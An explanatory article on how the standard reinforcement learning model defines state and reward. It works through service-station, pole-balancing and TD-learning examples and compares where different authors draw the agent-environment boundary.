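# How the standard reinforcement learning model defines state and reward

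## The agent, the environment and the signals between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A program acts on its surroundings, receives a number (the reward) that scores how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write that the method is appealing because a designer can steer a program by reward and punishment without having to work out how to do the task. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer for every training example. A reinforcement learner is told what reward its last action brought and what situation it is now in, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

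Several disciplines describe the same interaction in different terms. Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli and sends responses to its environment, and control engineers of a controller that sends control signals to a plant. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) collects these terms and gives payoff, gain, utility and, with the sign reversed, cost as other names for reward. Psychologists once used "reward" mainly for an object or event that pleases an animal. The current meaning, a number that the agent receives, seems to date from work on optimal control and operations research in the 1960s.

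### One time step

The *agent* is the part of the system that learns and chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything outside the agent, which can include a robot's own motors. Time advances in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto allow these steps to be any successive stages of decision, not just fixed intervals of time. Actions can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as going to graduate school.

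A step begins when an *observation* arrives, which is whatever the agent receives from the environment at that moment apart from the reward. The agent uses the observation to bring its state up to date. Its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, takes the state and yields an action. The action goes out and changes the environment, and the agent then receives a reward along with a new observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's share of this cycle as two equations, with z for the agent's state, a for the action, o for the observation and π for the policy:

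zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

aₜ₊₁ = π(zₜ₊₁)

SU is the state-update function. In the simplest design, z stores the *history*, the whole sequence of actions and observations so far. Because the history keeps growing, practical agents store a summary instead.

The word "state" thus has two uses. The *environment state* is the full condition of the environment, which together with the action fixes the probabilities of what happens next. The *agent state* is the summary that the agent works from, and, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it may not match the complete environment state. For example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from many places that each call for a different move. The basic set-up in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) does not assume that the observation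 gives complete information about the environment.

The *reward signal* is one number per step, whereas an observation can be a camera image or a long list of readings. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. In Sutton and Barto's example of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, the state might be sensor readings and a list of ingredients, the action a target temperature and stirring rate, and the reward the rate at which the vat produces the chemical.

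### A service station

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent runs a service station with room for one customer. At each step, the agent chooses between fast and slow service. Every customer pays one dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and always finishes within the step, while slow service is free and finishes within the step with probability 1/2. When the station is empty, neither mode costs anything.

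After each step the agent observes two things, whether a customer arrived and whether one departed. Its state is a single bit, S, which equals 1 if a customer is present and 0 if not, and the station opens empty. The agent can keep the bit up to date by simple counting:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + (1 if a customer arrived) − (1 if a customer departed)

The reward is the profit for the step, in dollars:

Rₜ₊₁ = (1 if a customer arrived) − (0.5 if Sₜ = 1 and the service was fast)

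Here are three steps of operation.

| Step | State before | Action | Observation | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | slow | arrival, no departure | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | fast | arrival and departure | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | slow | no arrival, no departure | 1 | 0 |

A customer arrives at the empty station and pays. Fast service then finishes that customer's job and another customer arrives immediately, so the station earns a dollar and spends 50 cents. On the last step, slow service does not finish the job, and the station has no income or cost.

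The state, reward and observation differ even in this small example. The state is 1 after each of the three steps, but the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, because the reward scores what has just happened and the bit records the current situation. The observation also differs from the state, since the agent observes "no arrival, no departure" both when an empty station stays empty and when a slow job continues. Only the bit distinguishes the two cases, because it carries the earlier arrival forward.

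### Return, policy and value

An agent that went after each reward separately would ignore what its actions do to later ones. The usual objective is therefore the *return*, a sum over all future rewards in which a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little more for every further step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

For the three steps above, with γ = 0.9 and nothing counted after them, the return is

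G₀ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.45

Working backwards with the identity Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which most of the theory depends on, gives the same figure. Sutton and Barto give the reward for action Aₜ the index t + 1 because it arrives together with the next state. Other writers, including Murphy, call it rₜ, so readers who move between papers have to check which index each one uses.

Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. For values between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Murphy calculates that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

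Discounting is one of several ways to combine rewards over time. An agent can also maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, or its long-run average reward per step, which Dong and colleagues use for the station. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this choice can change which action is best. In their example, an agent makes one decision, at the start, between three paths. The first leads quickly to a reward of 2 on every step, the second leads more slowly to 10 per step, and the third is the slowest and leads to 11. Over the next five steps, the first path is best because it is the only one that gives any reward, 6 in total. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best, but if γ drops to 0.2, the first is best again. The third has the highest long-run average. The rewards are the same in every case, so a reward function determines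 what the agent should do only once somebody has also chosen how to combine the rewards.

In general a policy may be random, and π(a|s) then stands for the probability of action a in state s. The *value function* of a policy gives the return to expect from each state when that policy picks the actions:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

A companion function, q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

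Suppose the station always uses fast service. In the environment that Dong and colleagues specify, a new customer then arrives as soon as the last one leaves, so an occupied station earns 50 cents on every step. With γ = 0.9 its value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The empty station is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. It may look odd that an empty station should be worth more than a busy one, but the customer who is already inside has already paid, and serving that customer still costs money. Value looks forward, and it is a prediction about rewards which the agent has to estimate from experience. (Some algorithms give the name "critic" to the part of the agent that learns this estimate, which is a different thing from the source of the reward.)

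### The Markov property

A table of values by state is only useful if the state contains what matters for the future. The *Markov property* makes that condition exact. A state has it if, once the state and the action are known, earlier history adds nothing to predictions of what follows:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ)

Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not as a claim that the world has no memory. If something in the past makes a difference to the future, the state has to include it.

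A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard mathematical form of a problem whose states have this property. In the version of Kaelbling and colleagues it consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

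The station becomes an MDP under the simplifying assumption that a new customer arrives with a fixed probability p whenever there is room. The problem then fits in three rows.

| State | Action | Probability that a customer is present next | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | either | p | p |
| occupied | fast | p | p − 0.5 |
| occupied | slow | 1/2 + p/2 | p/2 |

The third column is T and the fourth is R. In the full example, p is not fixed, because slow service damages the station's reputation and reduces later arrivals. The single bit leaves out this reputation, even though it affects p.

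In an MDP the value of each state depends only on the values of the states that can follow it. This relation is the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

For the occupied station under constant fast service, with p = 1, the equation reduces to v = 0.5 + 0.9v, whose solution is the 5 found above. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives an equation for the best achievable values. An agent that knows these values can act optimally by looking one step ahead. In the discounted case, there is always an optimal policy that uses no randomness and no information beyond the current state, a result Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Bellman in 1957. The problem becomes one of reinforcement learning when T and R are unknown and the agent has to learn how to act from samples of them.

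### Two ways to draw the model

Kaelbling and colleagues open their survey with a diagram of what they call the standard reinforcement-learning model. Its separate boxes are labelled T, I, R and B. T is the transition function, which takes the environment's state s and the agent's action a and produces the next state. I is the *input function*, which determines how the agent views that state, and the agent receives its output, i. R is the reward function, with output r. B is the agent's behaviour, which takes i and r and produces the next action.

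For most of its length, *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* takes I to be the identity function, which means that the agent perceives the exact state of the environment. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, gains 7 units and moves to state 15. Action 1 then loses it 4 units and returns it to state 65, where action 2 now gains 5 units and leads to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results, so transitions and rewards can be random, although the model holds their probabilities constant. The agent still always knows which state it is in, because it receives the state's number. A later part of the survey allows observations to be noisy or incomplete, and there the agent needs a state estimator, which the identity function had made unnecessary.

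The diagram in Sutton and Barto's chapter is simpler, and it is the picture that most newcomers will recognise. It has two boxes, agent and environment. An arrow for the action runs one way, and two arrows, for state and reward, run back. A single function describes the environment:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

The cycle of state, action and reward remains the way to teach the subject, as in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

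For an MDP, the simpler diagram loses no mathematical information. Summing p over rewards gives T, and averaging the reward under p gives R. But the diagram hides the fact that T, I and R can be chosen separately. If the station's owner rewards the agent for the number of customers it serves instead of for profit, arrivals, departures and service times work as before, so T stays the same. R changes, and so does the task, because fast service no longer lowers the reward. If the sensor at the exit breaks, I changes but T and R don't, and the agent has to do the same task without knowing when the station is empty. In the two-box diagram, both changes happen inside the environment box.

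The input function is the harder of the two to spot because the arrow is already labelled "state". That label combines three things that Murphy separates: a hidden world state w, an observation o and an agent state z. He obtains the MDP by setting them all equal and calling the result s. In practice, they are rarely equal. Sutton notes that the agent's state is often constructed in a fixed preprocessing step, and researchers then treat the result as if the agent had simply observed it. For programs that play Atari video games, the state may be the last four video frames plus the most recent action. An engineer chose this state representation before any learning began, but the two-box diagram has no place to show that choice.

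With I and R included again, any reinforcement learning system needs two separate rules, one that turns observations into a state and one that turns events into reward. At the service station, counting produces the state and a price list determines the reward. In other systems both rules are harder to specify, and there is also a choice about where to locate the reward rule. The standard model puts the source of reward, often called the critic, outside the agent. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) deliberately departs from Sutton and Barto on this point, defining reward as a function of the history, the latest action and the latest observation. The environment doesn't have to send a special reward signal, though an observation may happen to contain one.

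The choice matters even at the station, because the 50-cent charge applies only when a customer is present, so the reward depends on the state bit. An agent that is wrong about whether a customer is present acts badly, but it still receives the correct reward if the owner calculates the profit from the books and sends it the total. If the agent calculates the profit itself, it also gets the reward wrong.

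## Where the line between agent and environment is drawn

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, sensors and battery belong to the environment, even though they sit inside its casing. The agent, here the robot's controller, can pick any voltage for a motor, but how far the arm then moves also depends on friction, wear and the weight of the load. The rule also puts an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs outside the part of the animal that learns.

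### The limit of control

The line between agent and environment can fall inside a machine, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Separate components of the robot's control system interpret sensor readings, steer the robot and move its arm. The reinforcement learning agent only decides whether to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. The agent's state describes only one part of its environment, the battery inside the robot, whose charge is either high or low. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the agent receives a reward of −3.

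People can be part of the environment too. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent is the learning algorithm, and the environment includes any other agents and any human who supplies rewards.

The line depends on what the agent can control, not on what it knows. An agent at the service station that had memorised the price list could not make a customer pay two dollars, so the prices would still be part of its environment. An agent may even know every transition probability and the whole reward rule and still face a hard learning problem, just as somebody can understand exactly how a Rubik's Cube turns and still be unable to solve it.

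Even an agent's own computing can have effects that the agent does not control. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives the example of a program that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. The program's calculations use electricity that could otherwise go to the grid, so the paper proposes a reward equal to the energy gathered minus the energy spent on computing. The program can learn when a calculation gains more energy than it uses, but it cannot decide how much energy the calculation will use.

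Sutton and Barto accept that in animals and robots the reward presumably arises inside the body, and that an agent often knows much about how its rewards depend on its actions. They still put the reward computation outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task. If the station's agent could rewrite the price list, it could credit itself with a million dollars at every step, whatever service it gave. Every policy would then score the same, so the agent would have nothing to learn.

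The rule applies slightly differently to reward than to motors. A controller cannot dictate the movement of an arm because of how the machinery works, whereas an agent's inability to dictate its reward is more like a design requirement. A later section covers systems that fail to meet this requirement.

Designers can also draw the line in different places for the same system. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw it for a person driving a car. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques of the tyres on the road, the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or choices of where to go. Their other examples suggest that the answer depends on what the agent has to learn. For a robot arm that must move fast and smoothly, they make the actions motor voltages, because the agent needs direct control of the motors. The bioreactor's agent only sets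 targets, and ordinary controllers in the environment work to reach them. One robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. When a high-level agent decides to fetch a cup, that decision is its action and part of the state for the low-level agent that moves the arm.

The rule alone cannot determine where the line falls, because what an agent controls depends on which actions it has, and somebody has to choose those first. Sutton and Barto write that, in practice, selecting the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary.

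### An environment inside the body

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a reinforcement learning agent as the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. The rest of the animal or robot is part of that component's environment. The two-box diagram is easily read as showing a whole animal in one box and its surroundings in the other. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this view "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the model to real animals, because an animal's reward signals all come from inside it. Barto gives the same warning.

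Both papers therefore split the environment in two. The *external environment* is everything outside the animal. The *internal environment* is the systems inside the animal but outside the learning agent, including the critic that produces reward signals. The agent exchanges signals only with the internal environment, which exchanges sensations and actions with the external environment.

When a thirsty animal drinks from a pool, the agent decides to drink and the muscles turn that decision into a movement of the head. Water reaches the mouth and produces sensations. The critic combines them with the body's state of thirst and sends the agent a large reward signal. After a long drink, the same water would produce a smaller signal. Singh and colleagues call the agent's output "decisions" because the agent does not directly move anything in the outside world. Barto adds that a decision need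 not lead to movement, since it could instead release a hormone or adjust a setting in the nervous system.

The example also shows the difference between rewards and reward signals, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call by the same name. Both papers cite the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who defines rewards as objects or events "that make us come back for more" and says that reward signals come from neurons in the brain. The water is a reward in Schultz's sense, and the number that reaches the agent is a reward signal. A reward signal can occur without an external object. Barto's examples include a pat on the head, which comes from the external environment; a drink when thirsty, which depends on both the external and internal environments; and recalling a memory, which may involve only the internal environment.

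In Barto's notation the state has two parts, one internal and one external:

sₜ = (sₜ_internal, sₜ_external)

An experiment that Mollenauer published in 1971 shows why the internal part matters. Rats learned to run along an alley for food, and those that learned while hungry ran faster than those that learned while well fed. A third group learned while hungry and then ran the alley when well fed. These rats slowed down immediately, before they could learn that food was less rewarding on a full stomach. The alley and the food were the same as before, so a state that described only the external environment could not account for the change.

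Singh and colleagues say that their refinement does not materially change the framework, and this is right for the learning agent. Putting the internal and external environments back into a single box restores the original diagram, with the same signals passing between agent and environment. But the formal part of their paper adds that the internal environment computes the state as well as the reward. At each step it summarises the history and passes the summary to the learning component.

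The same passage also uses the word "agent" in a second sense. There, the agent receives observations from the external environment, acts on it, and has an internal environment, so the word covers the whole organism. Whether reward comes from inside or outside the agent depends on which sense the reader has in mind.

### Who computes the state and the reward

Legg and Hutter (2007) draw the line differently in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they need a way to give an agent a goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require language, and they point out that such explanations don't work very well even with a dog or a cat. They instead add a channel that carries a number for how good the agent's situation is. This number, the reward, is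 part of the *perception* that the environment sends at each step, so a perception is a pair such as (warm, 1.0). Their agent is a function that takes the whole history and gives a probability for each action, with no separate state.

The table compares their model with five others.

| Model | Where the state comes from | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kaelbling and colleagues | An input function, I, turns the environment state into the agent's input | A separate reward function, R, produces a number that the agent receives |
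| Sutton and Barto | The environment | The environment |
| Singh and colleagues | The internal environment | The critic, in the internal environment |
| Legg and Hutter | No separate state, as the agent uses the whole history | The environment, as part of the perception |
| Dong and colleagues | The agent | The agent, from its state, action and observation |
| Sutton | The agent's perception component | The world outside the agent |

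It is hard to tell where the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues draws the line, because its diagram puts I and R in separate boxes. But in its example dialogue about state 65, the environment tells the agent both the state and the reward, which puts the survey close to Sutton and Barto.

Moving the reward computation across the line changes less than one might expect. Dong and colleagues describe the environment only by the probability ρ(o | h, a) of each observation o, given the history h and the latest action a. The reward is then a function r(h, a, o). To turn this into an environment like Legg and Hutter's, which sends observation and reward together, define

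μ(o, r | h, a) = ρ(o | h, a) if r = r(h, a, o), and 0 otherwise.

Any policy still produces the same actions, observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so its expected return is unchanged. The conversion also works in reverse. If the environment sends a reward, the agent can include it in its observation and use a reward function that returns that part of the observation. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* follows this convention.

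In a game from Legg and Hutter's paper, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. A player who knows this rule can calculate the reward from the observation without waiting for the payout. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, whether the player or the environment calculates the reward.

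The equivalence holds only if the rule and its inputs stay the same. That condition was not met at the service station when the agent was wrong about whether a customer was present.

Moving the state computation between agent and environment has larger effects, which Jiang (2019) works out in detail in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. He starts from programs that play Atari games, which usually shrink the screen image before a neural network estimates the value of each action. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program does the same calculations either way, but the "correct" values it is supposed to learn are different.

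His smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Each run lasts one step. The learner cannot tell A from B, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the agent merges A and B, the environment has two states with true values 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong in each. If the environment merges them, it has one state with a random reward and a true value of 0.5, and the prediction is perfect. The average reward is 0.5 either way. But a standard theorem on the learner's performance guarantees 0.5 under the second description and only −0.5 under the first, which is uninformative because no reward in the example is below zero.

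With more actions, the best policy can change as well. Suppose, to extend Jiang's example, that the choices are these:

| Action | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that can tell A from B should go left in A and right in B, and will always earn 1. An agent that receives a single merged state should always play safe, and will earn 0.9. The policy "always go left" earns 0.5 under both descriptions. This fits Jiang's general finding that where the line is drawn does not affect the expected return of a fixed policy, measured from the start of a run, or the behavior of many algorithms. It does affect the value functions, the optimal policy and the *Bellman error*, which measures how far a set of values is from satisfying the Bellman equation.

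The difference can cause trouble when one program learns by imitating another. If the merged-state agent copies an expert that can tell A from B, it will see the expert choose left half the time and right half the time, but never the safe action. Copying these choices will earn it 0.5. Jiang proves that demonstrations from an expert with a finer view can be completely useless to the learner. He warns of a similar mismatch in work on Atari, where researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a search program that repeatedly restarts the game from a saved copy of its memory. If that copy includes the random number generator, the game is fully predictable to the search program but not to the network, which sees only the screen.

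### The objection that reward belongs inside the agent

The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that the reward mechanism should be part of the agent, and credits the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with making the case better. It starts from the premise that no animal has direct access to its environment, because its brain receives only electrical spikes and has to infer what is out there. Photons exist, for example, but the brain constructs colour. The post argues that reward is like colour, because nothing in the world arrives with a score attached and an agent has to infer from changes in the world that things have got better or worse.

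*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) had already made a similar complaint, arguing that an environment does not "give" rewards and that some of its states are merely more favourable than others, relative to an agent's goals and current internal state. Games are good evidence for this. A parent playing chess against a small child may want the child to win, while a tournament player in the same position wants to win. The rules and the board are identical, so the difference in what the two players want cannot come from the game.

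Much of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "agent". If the agent is the whole animal, the objectors are right, and Barto agrees with them, since he describes the critic as part of the animal's nervous system. In his account, the animal's internal environment infers from sensations whether something good has happened. The blog post quotes Sutton and Barto's statement that the reward computation is always external as the opposite view, but they write in the same section that rewards presumably arise inside the body. The post also argues that a reward generated wholly within the agent, such as a reward for surprise, breaks the basic assumption that reward comes from the environment. That follows only if "environment" means the world outside the body.

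A trained dog shows how both sides can be right. Legg and Hutter say that the dog's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, perhaps to get more treats, but flexible in a broad sense, because the trainer decides which tricks earn them. The trainer's rule for rewarding tricks with treats is outside the dog, while whatever makes a treat rewarding is inside it. A standard reinforcement learning model combines the two into one reward function, which it places outside the part of the dog that learns.

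Sutton's common model lets the agent build its own state from its observations, but places the generation of reward "formally, in the world". Even if the agent has to infer both from the same stream of signals, they differ in how much control it can safely have over them. The agent can safely revise how it forms its state because its rewards will show whether the revision helped. If it could revise its rewards just as freely, it would have nothing left to judge the revision by. Some standard therefore has to stay outside the agent's control, though it can be located in the same skull or computer program as the agent.

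The agent that Dong and colleagues describe, for example, computes its reward from its own state, which is close to what the objectors ask for. But the designer supplies the reward function before the agent starts, to express the designer's preferences, and the agent has no action that changes it. The reward is therefore inside the agent if the line is drawn by location, but outside it if the line is drawn by what the agent controls.

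Reward can also belong to neither the agent nor the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) uses "environment" only for where the agent is and what it can do there, and adds a separate "task", which consists of a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. One environment can then support any number of tasks, which suits the chess example. Legg and Hutter prefer to include reward in the environment because they want to test agents, and a description of the environment then describes the whole test.

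These are modelling choices, and the best one depends on the purpose. The objection is a fair criticism of how people read the two-box diagram, but it does not show a mistake in the theory, which works the same way wherever the reward originates. Barto points out that the theory takes a reward signal as given. He considers this an advantage because it lets the same methods serve many kinds of system. It also means the theory explains little about how an animal comes to find one thing good and another bad, which is the question that most interests the objectors.

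### Frames of reference

If the boundary is a choice, whether something is an agent at all may also be a matter of choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it is. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a further choice.

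Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a set of four choices, which they call a *reference frame*. The first is where to draw the system's boundary. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. The second is which variables to include in a causal model, which determines whether the system is the source of its actions. The third is what counts as a goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. The fourth is what counts as adaptation. A thermostat that always responds to the same temperature in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

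A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. An observer therefore cannot work out an animal's reward function from its behaviour alone, and needs some additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

The formal definitions partly support the view that the line is a matter of perspective. Legg and Hutter describe the agent by the probability of each action and the environment by the probability of each perception, both given the history so far. The two are the same kind of object, except that reward passes only from the environment to the agent. In the coin game, the guesser counts as the agent and the coins as the environment mainly because the guesser receives the money.

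Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a precise definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to later work. Their claim about boundaries has the firmest support, since Jiang has shown that important quantities change when the boundary moves. They go further when they call the choices arbitrary. Some boundaries are more useful than others, as the robot arm and the bioreactor show, and the paper leaves open how to choose a good frame. In engineering, the designer largely settles where the boundary lies by specifying the actions, observations and reward, but biologists studying an animal have no such specification.

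### More attention to environments than to agents

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has neglected the agent. Their first dogma, the "environment spotlight", is the habit of modelling environments in detail while treating the agent as little more than a means of solving them. As evidence, they note that environments have an obvious standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, which has many variants, including versions with only one state and versions in which the agent sees only part of the state. They find no clear standard model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm does not qualify, because it is only one example of how an agent could work.

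They say that researchers therefore struggle to define even common terms such as "model-based agent" precisely, and that the field's basic mathematics mostly leaves out questions about where an agent ends. They want to keep environment models but give agents similar attention.

The table above suggests one reason for the imbalance. When the environment supplies the state, the difficult work of perception is treated as part of the environment, and the agent has little to do except choose actions and learn from the results. Sutton's common model gives the agent four parts: perception, a policy, a value function, and a *transition model* that predicts the results of different actions. Sutton's model is one candidate for the missing standard, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan acknowledge that several recent proposals agree on many points.

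Some theorists have already moved in this direction. Mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms often depend on the number of states in the environment, which is effectively infinite for an environment like the World Wide Web. Dong and colleagues prove guarantees that depend on the number of states the agent keeps track of and on how much those states distort the values of actions, but not on the complexity of the environment.

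## The critic that supplies reward and the critic that predicts it

Reinforcement learning researchers use the word "critic" for two different things. In the standard model, the critic supplies the reward signal by a rule that the agent cannot change. An *adaptive critic* is a part of the agent that learns to predict the return, the discounted sum of future rewards. At the service station, the price list is the critic. An adaptive critic would have to learn from experience that, under constant fast service, an empty station is worth 5.5 and an occupied one 5.

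Both critics give a numerical rating of how well things are going, and Singh and colleagues warn readers not to confuse them. The two uses of "critic" come from engineering research published ten years apart.

### Learning with a critic

Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973), in *Punish/Reward*, described a simple adaptive system that learned to play blackjack. After a win, the system adjusted itself as if each of its decisions in that game had been right, and after a loss, as if the opposite of each decision had been right. It came close to the mathematician Edward Thorp's optimal strategy, although it started with no knowledge of the game or its object. Widrow and his co-authors called this method "learning with a critic".

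This kind of critic needs only the result of the game, whereas a teacher would have to supply the correct play for every hand. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) uses critics for this reason. Engineers seldom know the correct control signal at each moment, but they can often observe whether the output is changing in the right direction.

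However, the result of a game is a poor guide to any one decision in it. A player can foolishly draw another card and still win because the dealer goes bust, and the blackjack system would then reinforce the foolish draw along with every other decision in that game. Luck averages out over many games, but this takes longer when more decisions come before each result. The *temporal credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result.

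### The pole-balancing system

In the task that gave the adaptive critic its name, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a short track. At each time step, a controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The only outside evaluation is a failure signal, which comes when the pole tips too far or the cart hits the end of the track. Hundreds of pushes may come before a failure, and the signal does not indicate which of them caused it.

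An earlier program for this task, Michie and Chambers's BOXES, divided the possible situations into regions and stored one push for each. When the pole fell, the program worked out how long the pole had stayed up after entering each region, and kept whichever push had led to the longer time. Politis and Licata point out that the program learned only when it failed, so its learning slowed as its balancing improved.

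*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a system with two learning elements. The associative search element chose the pushes. The adaptive critic element learned to produce an evaluation more informative than the failure signal. Researchers now call the element that chooses actions the *actor* and the whole design an *actor-critic* system.

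Selfridge, Sutton and Barto reported in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* that a later simulated system with 162 regions typically took about 70 trials before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. Politis and Licata wrote their own version and found an error in the original program. After they corrected it, the 0.25-metre pole fell within a single time step, so they used a 10-metre pole instead. In a typical run, their system then passed 10,000 steps on its 28th trial. The learning rule therefore worked in a second implementation, but on an easier task, because a long pole tips slowly.

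### The temporal-difference error

The adaptive critic learns from the Bellman equation. Its short form, with r for the next reward, s′ for the next state and E for the average over what may happen next, is

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

The agent does not know v and has only an estimate, V. After one step it can compare its old estimate, V(s), with the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the new state. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

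δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means that things have turned out better than the agent predicted, and a negative δ means worse. The adaptive critic then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new figure, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

It may seem odd to correct one guess with another. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, compares the method to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", since the new figure includes one real reward and the old one did not. The improvement can be made exact. Subtracting the true value from the average of the new figure gives

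E[r + γV(s′)] − v(s) = γE[V(s′) − v(s′)]

If no estimate is wrong by more than 1, the average new figure is wrong by at most γ, or 0.9 when γ is 0.9. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, explain that an agent could instead wait for the actual return and use that as the target, but it would wait forever if its task never ended. With the TD rule, the agent needs to remember only the previous step.

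### When the only reward comes at the end

Barto's 1995 chapter describes a monkey that reaches for a morsel of food, picks it up and brings it to its mouth. For a numerical version, suppose the monkey passes through three states: hand at rest, hand at the food, and food in hand. It receives a reward of 1 when it tastes the food and 0 on every other step. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. All estimates start at 0, and the monkey makes the right movement every time. The table gives the TD error for each movement and the estimates at the end of each episode, rounded to two decimals.

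| Episode | δ, reaching | δ, picking up | δ, eating | V(at rest) | V(at food) | V(in hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| after many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, only eating produces an error, because the food was unexpected. The estimate for "food in hand" rises to 0.5. In the second episode, picking up the food leads to a state with a positive estimate, so this movement produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although no reward has arrived yet. By the third episode, the first movement also produces an error. The error for eating shrinks as the food becomes predictable.

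The actor uses the same number, δ. A positive δ makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it has just taken in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely to. Because the adaptive critic supplies a score immediately, the actor does not have to connect the reaching movement with a reward two steps later.

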